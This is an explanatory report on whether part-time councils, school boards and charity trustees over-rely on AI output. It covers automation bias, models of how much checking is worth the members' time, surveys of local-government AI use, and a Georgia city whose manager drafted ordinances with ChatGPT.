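# Do part-time oversight bodies defer too much to AI?

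## What are part-time oversight bodies, and what counts as deferring too much to AI?

A part-time oversight body is a council, board or committee whose members approve or review decisions alongside other work, with little or no staff of their own. Examples include town councils, school boards and charity trustees. Most members are lay people, who are not required to have professional training in the matters they decide. They vote based on papers that someone else has prepared, and those papers increasingly contain text, scores or summaries produced by an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

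It is hard to establish directly whether part-time oversight bodies accept AI output more readily than they should, because hardly any experiments have given a real board AI advice. Most of the evidence comes from individuals working alone, many of them pilots or doctors, so it doesn't apply directly to a part-time board whose members decide together. "Deferring too much" can mean accepting AI output without checking it, or checking it and still reaching the wrong conclusion. A board that follows a good adviser nearly all the time may be doing nothing wrong.

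### Who decides and who writes the papers

The National Association of Local Councils (NALC) counts some 10,000 parish, town and community councils in England, with 100,000 unpaid councillors. According to NALC's *The Good Councillor's Guide* (2024), the smallest councils may spend under £1,000 a year and the largest over £4 million, but all have the same legal duties. Each council sets an annual budget and uses it to set the precept, its share of residents' council tax. It also comments on planning applications and may run allotments, playing fields or a cemetery. A paid clerk draws up the agenda, has the final say on its contents and sends it out at least three clear days before the meeting. Councillors may not decide anything that isn't on the agenda. The clerk also advises them on whether their proposed decisions are lawful.

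Small American cities divide the work in much the same way. In Clarkston, Georgia, a mayor and four council members make all policy decisions, a manager they appoint runs the administration, and the clerk's office assembles the agenda packet, according to City of Clarkston's *City Administration* page. City of Ludington's *City Council Job Description* requires members in the Michigan city to read the packet before each of two monthly meetings. A Kentucky city's *City Council* page lists tax rates, borrowing, zoning and the compulsory purchase of land among the council's powers, which members exercise for modest part-time pay. Georgia's cities can also use a consent agenda, which the Georgia Municipal Association's *City Clerk Handbook* describes as a group of routine items that the council approves with one motion and one vote. The council discusses an item separately only if someone asks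 to pull it out.

A volunteer school board in a small American district adopts the budget, sets policy, approves contracts and hires the superintendent, who runs the district's schools. The superintendent's office writes most of the papers the board votes on. The trustees of a small English charity approve its budget, annual accounts and larger grants, and are legally responsible for how it runs. A director or treasurer usually drafts their papers. In a charity with no employees, one trustee drafts them for the rest.

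So the members have the authority, but most of what they know about an item comes from the person who wrote it up. The papers often include a staff recommendation, which is the course of action that paid officials propose. This makes it harder to tell who is deferring to AI. If a clerk pastes an AI system's paragraph into a report and the council adopts it, the council may have deferred only to the clerk, whom it has good reason to trust, while the clerk deferred to the AI. Some members will not know that AI was involved.

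### Complacency and bias

This vocabulary comes from aviation and from process control, where a human operator watches automatic regulators run a chemical plant, power station or similar works. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the operator's skill and awareness fade as the automatic system becomes more capable, leaving the operator least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to present-day AI agents. The irony fits lay members less well than it fits a clerk who used to write the reports by hand, since most lay members never had the skill to lose.

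In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and wrote that it can lead to monitoring failures or decision biases.

**Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose an AI tool assigns invoices to budget headings and gets 1 in 100 wrong, at a cost of £5 each time. A council that never checks it is being sensible. Never checking would be complacent if the same tool drafted the conditions of a building contract and got 1 in 100 of those wrong, at a cost of £50,000 each time. A missed error doesn't prove complacency, because someone may have checked the item and not noticed the error. The detection rate is the chance that a given person who checks an item containing an error will find it. For a lay member reading a drainage calculation, it may be close to zero however long they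 spend on it.

**Automation bias** is giving an automated output too much weight against other evidence, or using it instead of looking for evidence. A school board member is biased but not complacent if they read both the AI summary of a consultation and the parents' letters, see that the two conflict, and go with the summary only because software wrote it. A member who never opens the letters may well be both biased and complacent.

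Researchers mostly studied automation complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and proposed a single model based on attention. In their review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot flying by hand through bad weather may only glance now and then at an automatic engine monitor. A councillor with three days to read a packet of twenty agenda items has a similar problem, but an effect that occurs within seconds in a cockpit may not carry over unchanged to a task that lasts days.

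Bias and complacency produce two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines them in terms that go back to research from 2000. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An error of commission happens when a person adopts wrong output without evaluating it critically.

In a hypothetical error of omission, a town council's clerk runs the monthly payments through an AI tool that looks for anomalies. The tool flags two payments, and the members discuss both and approve the rest, including a contractor's invoice that the council already paid in March. In a hypothetical error of commission, the tool drafts the council's response to a planning application and recommends no objection because the site is outside the flood zone. The council adopts the draft even though the flood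 map in the same packet shows the site inside the zone.

A member can find the second mistake by comparing two documents. Nothing in the papers points to the first, so a member has to think of going back to the ledger to find it. This makes AI summaries troublesome, because a summary that omits the one important letter reads just as well as one that includes it.

### What the International AI Safety Report adds

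The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They treat it as persisting with new AI tools, and write that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, although its size and persistence "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability".

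That last sentence is the most useful one for a council, but it rests on only one systematic review, published in a medical informatics journal in 2017, before today's chatbots. A council could still usefully ask what each factor would look like in a meeting.

Some tasks are easier to check than others. A member can compare a payments list with the bank statement, but has nothing equivalent to compare with a draft youth strategy. The interface also matters. For most members it is the meeting packet, and accepting an item on a consent agenda takes no effort, while objecting takes some. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, so the consent agenda looks like a risky place for AI-drafted items. But those participants were labelling data alone, with no colleagues or public gallery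 present.

Members of an English council are accountable collectively. NALC explains that decisions belong to the whole council, and that the minutes record the outcome but not who said what. When everyone lets an error through, no individual member is named as responsible for it. This may make each member check less, but that is only a plausible guess.

One remedy Bengio and colleagues list is to make people think slowly and deliberately before they settle on an answer. Procedures that do this are called cognitive forcing. For example, a body might have its members record their own answers before they see the advice.

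### Counting both kinds of mistake

Experiments usually measure reliance on AI with two rates. **Over-reliance** is following AI advice when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. **Under-reliance** is rejecting AI advice when it is right, measured as the share of correct recommendations that people reject. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped.

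Three hypothetical boards each review the same 100 AI recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The first board accepts everything. The second rejects 10 at random to look independent, and on average 9 of those are right and 1 is wrong. The third checks the recommendations as best it can and also rejects 10, of which 6 are wrong.

| Board | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
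|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 82 |
| Checks, then rejects 10 | 86 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 4% | 92 |

The board that accepts everything has the worst possible over-reliance and still decides correctly 90 times, but it adds nothing because it repeats every error the AI makes. The board that rejects at random stops one bad recommendation but also rejects nine good ones, so it makes 18 mistakes instead of 10. The minutes would show the same 90% acceptance rate for the random board and the careful one, so a board's rejection rate is a poor test of whether it is doing its job.

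If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, rejecting recommendations helps only when more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. Usually one kind is worse. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which counts as 1. The accepting board's total harm is then 10*k* and the random board's is 9*k* + 9, so the two are equal at *k* = 9. Above that, the random board does less harm, but rejecting all 100 recommendations would do even less, at 90. At those stakes, nobody should use a tool with this error rate unless someone can tell its good advice from its bad.

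All of this assumes that the correct answer is known. Mitchell and colleagues point out that open-ended output such as long-form text often has no single correct answer, and much of what reaches a council is like that. Experimenters have to choose tasks with known answers, so their results already apply less directly to a real agenda.

Figures from other measures are not interchangeable with those in the table. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists judge each image alone and then, two weeks later, with AI help. They counted automation bias only where wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. Over-reliance is broader because it also includes cases that the person would have got wrong unaided. Counting automation bias this way requires a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's advice, which boards hardly ever keep.

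For estimates there is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a charity's trustees guess that a new roof will cost £20,000, an AI tool estimates £30,000, and they budget £27,000. They have moved £7,000 of the £10,000 gap towards the tool's estimate, so they gave its advice a weight of 0.7. Rosbach and colleagues report that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Trustees who know nothing about roofs could reasonably give the advice more weight, and a trustee who is a roofer should probably give it less. We can't tell whether 0.7 is too high or too low without knowing whether the trustees or the tool are better at pricing roofs.

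### Too much compared with what?

Judging whether a body defers too much to AI requires a comparison. Three useful ones are how accurate the AI is, how far the body would follow the same advice from a human, and what better-trained or less hurried people do with that advice.

If a tool is right on 90 items in 100 and the members alone would be right on 75, following it every time improves their decisions, even at an over-reliance of 100%. But a small council seldom knows either accuracy rate for its own kind of business. An average can also hide selective adherence, which is following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. For example, a hardship fund's trustees could accept the AI's low scores without question for applicants they already distrust, query its low scores for everybody else, and still have a respectable over-reliance figure.

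Comparing an AI system with a human adviser tests whether a body defers to AI more than it would to a person. Part-time bodies already rely heavily on their officials, and NALC calls the clerk the first point of contact for trusted advice on the rules. A council that accepts 97 of 100 recommendations from its clerk and 97 of 100 from an AI system shows no particular bias towards AI, though it may trust both too much. Equal treatment is not necessarily right either, because the clerk is in the room, can answer questions about the figures and can lose the job over a bad mistake. A clean test would keep the wording of the advice the same and change only whether it is attributed to the clerk or the AI system.

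To measure how much the part-time arrangement worsens decisions, we can compare the body with better-trained or less hurried people given the same advice. Suppose a planning officer with a free afternoon accepts 3 of the 10 wrong recommendations and a council accepts 8. The extra 5 are due to inexperience and haste. They don't show that the councillors were careless, since they may have used the hours they had as well as anyone could. Trained people also accept some wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues' 28 participants were all trained in pathology, and they still gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones at a rate of about 7%.

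## How much checking can a part-time body afford?

A councillor who accepts a wrong recommendation after forty minutes with the meeting packet may have done all the checking that time allowed. Before we call a body too deferential, we need to know how many hours its members have, who helps them, and how many errors they could catch in that time. Councillors and school board members have reported their hours in surveys, but nobody seems to have timed them checking AI output, so we have to model how many errors they could catch.

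### Hours, papers and notice

NALC estimates that England's 100,000 parish and town councillors give over 14 million hours a year. That is about 140 hours each, or 12 a month, to cover reading as well as meetings, residents' complaints and everything else. The estimate appears on a conference leaflet, so it is only a rough guide.

Members of England's larger councils (the districts, counties and cities above the parishes) give far more time. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents those councils, emailed all 16,930 of their members, and 30% replied. According to the LGA's *National census of local authority councillors 2022*, respondents spent an average of 22.4 hours a week on council business, or about 97 a month. One in five spent ten hours a week or fewer. The average week included 7.9 hours of council meetings, 6.6 of dealing with residents, 4.4 with community groups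 and 3.5 of other work. These four categories account for all 22.4 hours, so the census didn't count reading papers separately. Some councillors may have counted it under meetings. If they all counted it under "other work", they read for at most 3.5 hours a week on average.

Welsh county councillors work an average of 28 hours a week, according to Democracy and Boundary Commission Cymru's *Research shows Councillors working 28 hours per week*. In a separate LGA survey on pay, reported by Local Government Lawyer, many English councillors thought they needed around 35 hours a week to do the job well. These roles are part-time only in name, so their hours are a poor guide to those of a village council.

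American school boards look more like the parishes. Valant, Perera and Zerbino (2026), in *Main findings from a survey of America’s school board members*, report that 3% of members in small districts spend 40 hours a month or more on board work, compared with 30% in large ones. So nearly everyone on a small board gives less than ten hours a week, but the typical member could be giving five hours a month or thirty-five. Across all districts, 58% of members also have a full-time job. In New Zealand, elected office is the main occupation of 32% of members in Local Government New Zealand's *Elected Members’ Census 2022* (2023), which received 411 replies to 1,607 questionnaires.

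The amount of reading that has to fit into those hours is less certain. *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025), a report by the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, claims that councillors in New Zealand often receive hundreds of pages of complex reports only days before important votes. The report gives no page counts, and its purpose is to argue that councillors should have AI tools, but the claim is plausible. At two minutes a page, reading a 200-page packet once, without checking any of it, takes six hours and forty minutes, which is more than half of an English parish councillor's monthly hours. If the packet arrives with the statutory three clear days' notice, a member with a job has to find that time over a few evenings.

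None of these surveys covers the trustees of small charities. The closest evidence is from the volunteers who govern England's state schools, including academy trusts, which are charities. More than a quarter of them are considering resigning because of the time and pressure involved, according to the National Governance Association's *Taking stock of governance workload*. This suggests that the hours they already give leave little room for extra work, but the figure doesn't measure those hours.

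### Pay, training and staff

Pay buys part-time members very little extra time. California lets school boards pay their members but doesn't require it, and many members are unpaid. *Local Control in a Time of Change* (Marsh, Schueler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the legal limits on pay. Until the end of 2025, a district with fewer than 150 students could pay a member at most $60 a month. The monthly cap is now $600 for districts of up to 1,000 students and rises to $4,500 for those with more than 60,000. Employees in England who serve as councillors or school governors have a right to reasonable time off work, and the government is consulting on changes to the rules, as NALC (2026) told its members in July.

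Members get little training in the areas where AI is likely to matter. California requires its board members to train in ethics and school finance. The 801 members who answered Marsh and colleagues' survey, 17.5% of those invited, were confident about much of their work but wanted more help with using data to evaluate programmes and make decisions. Members need that skill to question an AI-generated score. Most members do have a good general education. Valant and colleagues found that four in five American school board members have at least a bachelor's degree, and 64% of the councillors in the LGA's census have a degree or equivalent. But a degree in history, for example, doesn't give a councillor the expertise to assess a drainage scheme.

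Most small councils can't pass the checking to staff either. Derounian (2023), in *levelling up begins at ground level*, reports on a 2021 survey of English and Welsh local councils by the Society of Local Council Clerks and a university research centre. About 34% of clerks worked full-time, up from only 4% in 1991. The other two-thirds still had to fit the agenda, the accounts and the correspondence into part of a week. About 17% of councils had no training budget.

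Outsiders don't make up the difference. In the same survey, 77% of councils said the local press did not attend their meetings, and only one in ten streamed them live. Many councils also have empty seats, which leaves fewer people to read the packet. After the May 2022 elections, 57% of parish and town councils had vacancies, according to NALC.

Michigan's local governments have similar trouble. Many struggle to find residents willing to run for office or serve on boards, according to a report listed among the publications from *The Spring 2025 Michigan Public Policy Survey* by the Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP). Karoub's *Michigan's local governments make progress on budgeting* reports that CLOSUP's director, Stephanie Leiser, named lack of time or expertise as a stubborn barrier to better budgeting. That survey drew replies from 1,328 jurisdictions, 72% of the state's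 total, including villages and townships. No survey of small governments about AI has come close to that level of response.

These shortages are older than generative AI. Marsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which many school boards left much of the decision-making to their superintendents. A board that approves an AI-drafted paper with little scrutiny may be continuing an old habit of deference. Only experiments can show whether hurried members also accept more of the wrong advice that they do read.

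### AI use and rules in small governments

The surveys of AI use mostly cover officials, so we can learn from them what may be going into the papers but very little about what members do with those papers.

*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a University of Pittsburgh survey of 35 Pennsylvania officials in the summer of 2026, mostly senior staff in townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, chiefly to write, summarise and take meeting notes. More than a quarter used personal, free accounts for work. Most had no policy on generative AI, and about two-fifths described their leaders' attitude to it as neutral or unclear. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, ahead of money.

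The respondents volunteered, and people who use AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Even if the 35 respondents had been a random sample, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The survey also mostly missed townships with fewer than 5,000 people.

Croce and Siddiki (2025), in *What Municipalities Really Want*, surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State. Many were from rural towns and villages, so this sample is the closest of these to a small council. A third reported that their municipality already used AI tools. They were moderately comfortable with AI that gives residents information and much less comfortable with AI in democratic processes. Rural officials were especially wary of it in deliberation and decision-making, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC). This is some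 evidence against the idea that small places will defer to anything a computer produces, but it comes from a brief questionnaire about AI in general. An official who dislikes the idea of AI in decisions could still approve a report without knowing that AI wrote half of it. NYSAC also describes the 52 officials as representing municipalities "across 57 counties", which seems inconsistent with one municipality each. Perhaps 57 is the number of counties that Croce and Siddiki approached.

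The largest and oldest of the surveys aimed at local governments is *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers. It collected 635 responses in April and May 2024. Of those who answered the question on use, 51% ticked none of the listed uses of AI. About 13% used it for local policy work such as budget modelling, and some wrote in that they used it to draft staff reports for council agendas. Only 9% had an organisation-wide policy or strategy, and 4.5% had organisation-wide training. The elected body itself had adopted a resolution on AI in 0.6% of cases, about four governments.

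Chief administrators and their deputies gave most of the answers, so the sample leans towards places that can afford a manager. The answers also describe the spring of 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. ICMA's website puts the policy figure at 3%, but the full summary puts it at 9% and supports that with a table of 619 responses, so the 3% is probably a mistake.

A more serious disagreement is about how many small towns took part. Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college, wrote in Route Fifty in January 2026 that only 12 of the ICMA respondents came from places with under 5,000 people (*While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own*). ICMA says that 10% of respondents, or about 63, came from places with under 2,500. The two figures can't both be right, since every town under 2,500 is also under 5,000.

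ICMA's figure is better because ICMA ran the survey and repeats the share in the full summary, on its website and in its own article about the results. Henley names no table or other source for the count of 12 small towns. The count may come from a subset of the answers, but that is a guess. The percentages that Henley bases on it should also be dropped. By Henley's account, 83% of the small towns (10 of 12) called AI a priority and 92% (11 of 12) used it, which would be odd in a survey where half of all respondents reported no use.

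Henley's complaint still holds after the correction. According to the same Route Fifty article, more than 10,000 American municipalities have fewer than 1,000 residents and another 4,000 have between 1,000 and 5,000. Sixty-three replies are little evidence about so many towns, especially since they came from towns organised enough to answer a managers' association. ICMA's summary also doesn't split its results by population, so readers can't separate those 63 towns' answers from the rest.

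The surveys with larger samples cover bigger organisations. The LGA's *State of the Sector* (2025) draws on answers from heads of IT and other senior officers at 104 of England's 317 larger councils. Of these councils, 95% were using or exploring AI and 41% managed its risks with a specific AI policy. District councils, the smallest of the group, had the lowest response rate, at 24%. The LGA also carried over some answers from its previous survey, and by its counts about 31 of the 104 councils did not update theirs.

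Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, surveyed 54 American municipal officials and reports that 33% had an AI policy or framework. A vendor's contacts are likely to be further along with AI than most officials. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed 2,000 state and local government employees, of whom 46% used AI at work and 17% used it daily. This is the most reliable of these figures on individual use, but a state agency employee's job differs greatly from a village clerk's.

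The samples behind the 9%, 33% and 41% figures for AI policies differ too much to show a rising trend. The safest course for a small council is to assume that its officials may be using AI and to ask them.

### When a check is worth making

Let *p* be the chance that an item contains an error and *d* the member's detection rate. Let *L* be the loss that the member would avoid by finding it, and *c* the cost of the member's time. A check is worth making when

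*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left-hand side is what an average check saves. Most checks save nothing, because the item was sound or the member missed the error.

The tool that drafts building-contract conditions has a 1% chance of making a £50,000 error, so a check with a detection rate of 0.3 saves 0.01 × 0.3 × £50,000 = £150 on average. If the check takes an hour and we value a member's hour at £15, it is worth ten times its cost. If the error is in an engineering calculation and the member's detection rate is 0.02, the same hour saves an average of £10, which is less than it costs, and the member should spend it on something else, such as finding an engineer. For the tool that puts £5 invoices under the wrong budget heading, even a perfect checker would save only 5p an invoice.

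*L* is the loss that checking avoids, which can be much smaller than the damage the error does. If a trustee spots a flaw in a grant agreement an hour after the chair has signed it, it may be too late to avoid any of the loss. So when papers arrive late, checking them is less valuable as well as more rushed.

An unpaid hour is also worth whatever else the member could have done with it, which for someone with 12 hours a month may be checking a different item. A sensible member would rank the items by how much an hour on each would save, start at the top and stop when the hours run out. The amount an hour would save on the best item left unchecked then sets *c*. This is why the same report can be worth checking at a council with a short agenda but not at one with a long agenda, even though it is equally risky at both.

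Checking can also do harm, because a member may object to an item that was fine. If *f* is the chance of objecting to a sound item and *W* is the cost of the resulting delay, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

With an error rate of 5%, 19 items in 20 are sound, so even a small *f* matters. If members wrongly object to a tenth of the sound items and each objection costs £200, false alarms add £19 to the average cost of a check, which is more than the £15 hour. The simpler condition is good enough when a false alarm leads only to a quick question to the clerk.

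Under this model, we should not call a council complacent for skipping some checks when it has spent all its hours on the most valuable ones. The errors it misses do just as much damage as if it were complacent, but it lacks the time to catch them, so telling its members to be more vigilant won't help.

### Why better AI gets fewer checks

Suppose an hour's check still costs £15 and the detection rate is still 0.3. If the AI makes serious errors in 5% of items, the check is worthwhile when the loss avoided by catching an error is more than £15 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3) = £1,000. If the error rate falls to 1%, the threshold rises to £5,000. A council that then stops checking items where that loss is between £1,000 and £5,000 is behaving rationally.

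A council that checks less after its AI tool improves may still let fewer errors through than before. If the tool makes errors in 5% of items and the council catches half of them, errors remain in 2.5% of items. If the tool's error rate then falls to 1%, errors remain in only 1% of items even if the council checks nothing. So a fall in checking after a tool improves is not enough to show complacency.

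The council becomes complacent when it also stops checking the £50,000 contract. At a 1% error rate, an hour spent checking it still saves £150 on average, but "99% accurate" sounds like a reason to check nothing. The overall error rate may also not apply to the item under review. A tool that rarely makes mistakes on routine road closures could make many on land sales, and the council may never have tested it on one.

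Members can also be wrong about the error rate, and a clean record is weak evidence that it is low. Suppose they have checked 20 items and found no errors. If the true error rate is 5%, each check has a 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% chance of finding an error, and the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is about 94%. The council has therefore learned very little about whether its tool's error rate is 5% or 1%. It would be a mistake to relax because of that record, and a worse mistake to relax because no errors have been found when nobody has checked for them.

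If the council stops checking, it also stops getting this evidence. The supplier may change the underlying model, or the clerk may start using the tool for a new kind of report, and the error rate can rise without anyone noticing. The basic condition includes only the errors that checks catch, not what the council learns about the tool from checking. This is a reason to keep checking a few items at random even below the threshold.

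More accurate AI could also come with more reports to check. If it halves the error rate but makes reports so quick to write that the agenda doubles from 20 items to 40, the expected number of errors stays the same. Members working the same hours can then check only half as large a share of the agenda. The New Zealand Initiative proposes giving councillors AI summaries to help them keep up. This could save reading time, but each summary is another AI output that may be wrong.

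### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The detection rate of 0.3, in particular, is not a measurement of real councillors.

A council of seven receives a packet of 20 AI-drafted items. Each item has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, so the packet contains one on average. Checking an item takes an hour, and each member has five hours. A member has a 30% chance of finding an error in an item they check.

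A conscientious member working alone can check 5 of the 20 items. If the member doesn't know which items are riskier, any given error has a 5/20 = 0.25 chance of being in one of those five. The member has a 0.3 chance of finding an error in an item they check, so on average they find 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5%, of the errors.

Now suppose all seven members check the same five items, perhaps the first five on the agenda. If an error is in one of these, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.92. But three-quarters of the errors are in items that nobody opened, so the council finds only about 23% of all errors (0.25 × 0.92).

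If they divide the packet instead, their 35 hours are enough for two members to check each of 15 items and one member to check each of the other 5. Two members have a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 chance of finding an error, and one has a 0.3 chance. The average over the packet is (15 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ 20 = 0.4575, or about 46%. This doubles the share of errors the council finds in the same 35 hours, because the first person to check an item adds far more to the chance of finding an error than the seventh does.

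All this assumes that members miss errors independently of one another, which is optimistic. Seven lay members may all miss the same mistake in a drainage calculation for the same reason. In the worst case, they all find the same 30% of errors and miss the rest, so a second reader adds nothing.

| Who checks what | Errors found if members are independent | Errors found if all have the same blind spots |
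|---|---|---|
| One member, five items | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Seven members, the same five items | 23% | 7.5% |
| Seven members, all 20 items divided | 46% | 30% |

Real councils probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Dividing the packet wins in both, and its advantage is greater when members think alike.

Knowing where errors are likely would help further. Suppose five items carry half the total risk and the members know which five. They could put four readers on each of those and one on each of the other 15, which again takes 35 hours. If the readers are independent, they find about 53% of the errors. In practice, the members may misjudge which five items carry the most risk.

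Shorter checks may help more than better targeting. A member who spends 15 minutes on each item instead of an hour can cover all 20 in five hours. This works better than the slow method if the quick check's detection rate is above 0.075, a quarter of the original 0.3. Opening a sample of a report's references might well exceed that rate for some kinds of error, but skimming for tone and spelling probably wouldn't.

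Dividing the work involves difficulties that the arithmetic leaves out. Someone has to allocate the items within a few days of the packet's arrival, and members have to trust colleagues they may have run against in the last election. Whoever finds an error still has to persuade the others. California's Brown Act requires school boards to meet in public, so members there should get legal advice before comparing findings outside a meeting.

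The council may not have the time either. At NALC's average, seven parish councillors work 84 hours a month in total, and this one round of checking would take 35 of them. If two seats are vacant, the council has 25 hours for checking. It can still check every item once and five of them twice, but the share of errors it finds drops from 46% to about 35%.

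## How do AI outputs reach councils and boards?

AI output can reach a council or board in at least four ways, each of which removes a different check. An official may use AI to draft a paper, a consultant may include AI output in a report, a vendor's software may produce a score or an alert, or a member may ask a chatbot to summarise the papers. Members can be sure that AI was involved only in the last case.

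### Drafts by staff

When an official drafts a paper with a chatbot, members see an ordinary staff report with the official's name on it. They lose the checking that the official used to do while writing. An official who writes a water ordinance without a chatbot has to decide what the fees should be, and will probably ring the water department to ask. If a chatbot writes the draft, it fills in a fee, and the paper looks just as finished.

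The most detailed example comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. Hsieh published the results in the AI newsletter Transformer as *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

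Spell often does work that a bigger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the investigation, reports that he at first used ChatGPT mostly to revise emails. By spring 2025 he was using it several times almost every weekday, and the city was regularly adopting ordinances, resolutions and policies in which ChatGPT had written substantial parts. Some set rules on zoning variances, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers.

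### The data centre ordinance

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no rules for one. He found regulations that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and on 23 December he pasted them into ChatGPT and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. A month later, the county was still revising what was probably the same proposal (DeKalb County, 2026).

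The council passed the ordinance 3-0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member said they didn't know who had put the ordinance together, "but that's really good work on that", according to Transformer. ChatGPT had written most of it, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules for testing generators.

Much of the ordinance looks sensible. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists a 500-foot setback from homes (300 feet in some cases), day and night noise limits, and a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. But Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which retells Hsieh's findings, describes two odd provisions. One allowed large data centres in light and heavy industrial zones, although Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The other let the city manager waive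 the cooling requirement. The reference to a heavy industrial zone may be left over from DeKalb's proposal, which mentions an industrial district called M-2, but that is a guess.

The bigger problem was that the city had not held a public hearing. Georgia law requires one before a zoning decision, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The request was on the zoning board's published agenda, and The Current's *The Tide* (2026) brought it to local readers' attention in April.

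Spell learned about the missing hearing that month, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The prompt made headlines, but he wrote it weeks after the vote, so it does little to explain how the council came to pass the ordinance.

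Tovey withdrew the request by early May, after the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off. In a public notice, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell also recommended a moratorium on data centres. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

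ChatGPT made it possible to finish a draft of the ordinance without involving a lawyer, and a lawyer who spent two days on it would probably have asked about the hearing. But ChatGPT did not directly cause the missing hearing. Even a flawless ordinance would have needed one, and a city can forget to hold a hearing when a lawyer writes the draft too.

### What "human review" meant in Kingsland

Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance and that AI is not running the city. He added that if ChatGPT produces a document that meets the city's needs without editing, the city uses it.

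An ordinance on backflow (water running the wrong way through the pipes) gives some idea of how good that review was. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for a draft. ChatGPT ended its reply by offering to turn the draft into a full ordinance with definitions and a transition plan, and 40 seconds later Spell answered "yes". He also said yes to a resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and to a guide for staff and customers. The session took about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

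The length of a session shows only how long the drafting took. Staff could have reviewed the text at any time in the following two weeks, or eleven weeks for the data centre ordinance. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) is therefore too quick to treat sessions this short as evidence that human oversight failed in practice.

The fees are better evidence. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the backflow package should have been a one-off charge, and did not recognise another of the fees. So the person in Kingsland who knew most about water charges either never saw the package before the vote or saw it and missed the mistake.

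According to the AI Governance Institute, the city passed an anti-discrimination policy even faster, four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt, and changed only the contact details. A policy on pregnant workers took about 15 seconds to generate. Standard policies like these may need few changes, so adopting them nearly verbatim isn't necessarily a mistake.

An ordinance on tiny houses needed more local judgement. Hsieh showed it to a planning official from another county, who found many of its provisions vague. One required a minimum distance from the nearest home but did not make clear whether to measure to the building or the property line. When Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask ChatGPT where they came from. If a council member had asked Spell the same question before the vote, they would have learned that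 nobody at city hall could explain the text.

Nobody told the council before these votes that AI had written the drafts, according to the AI Governance Institute, and Kingsland has no documented policy on AI use.

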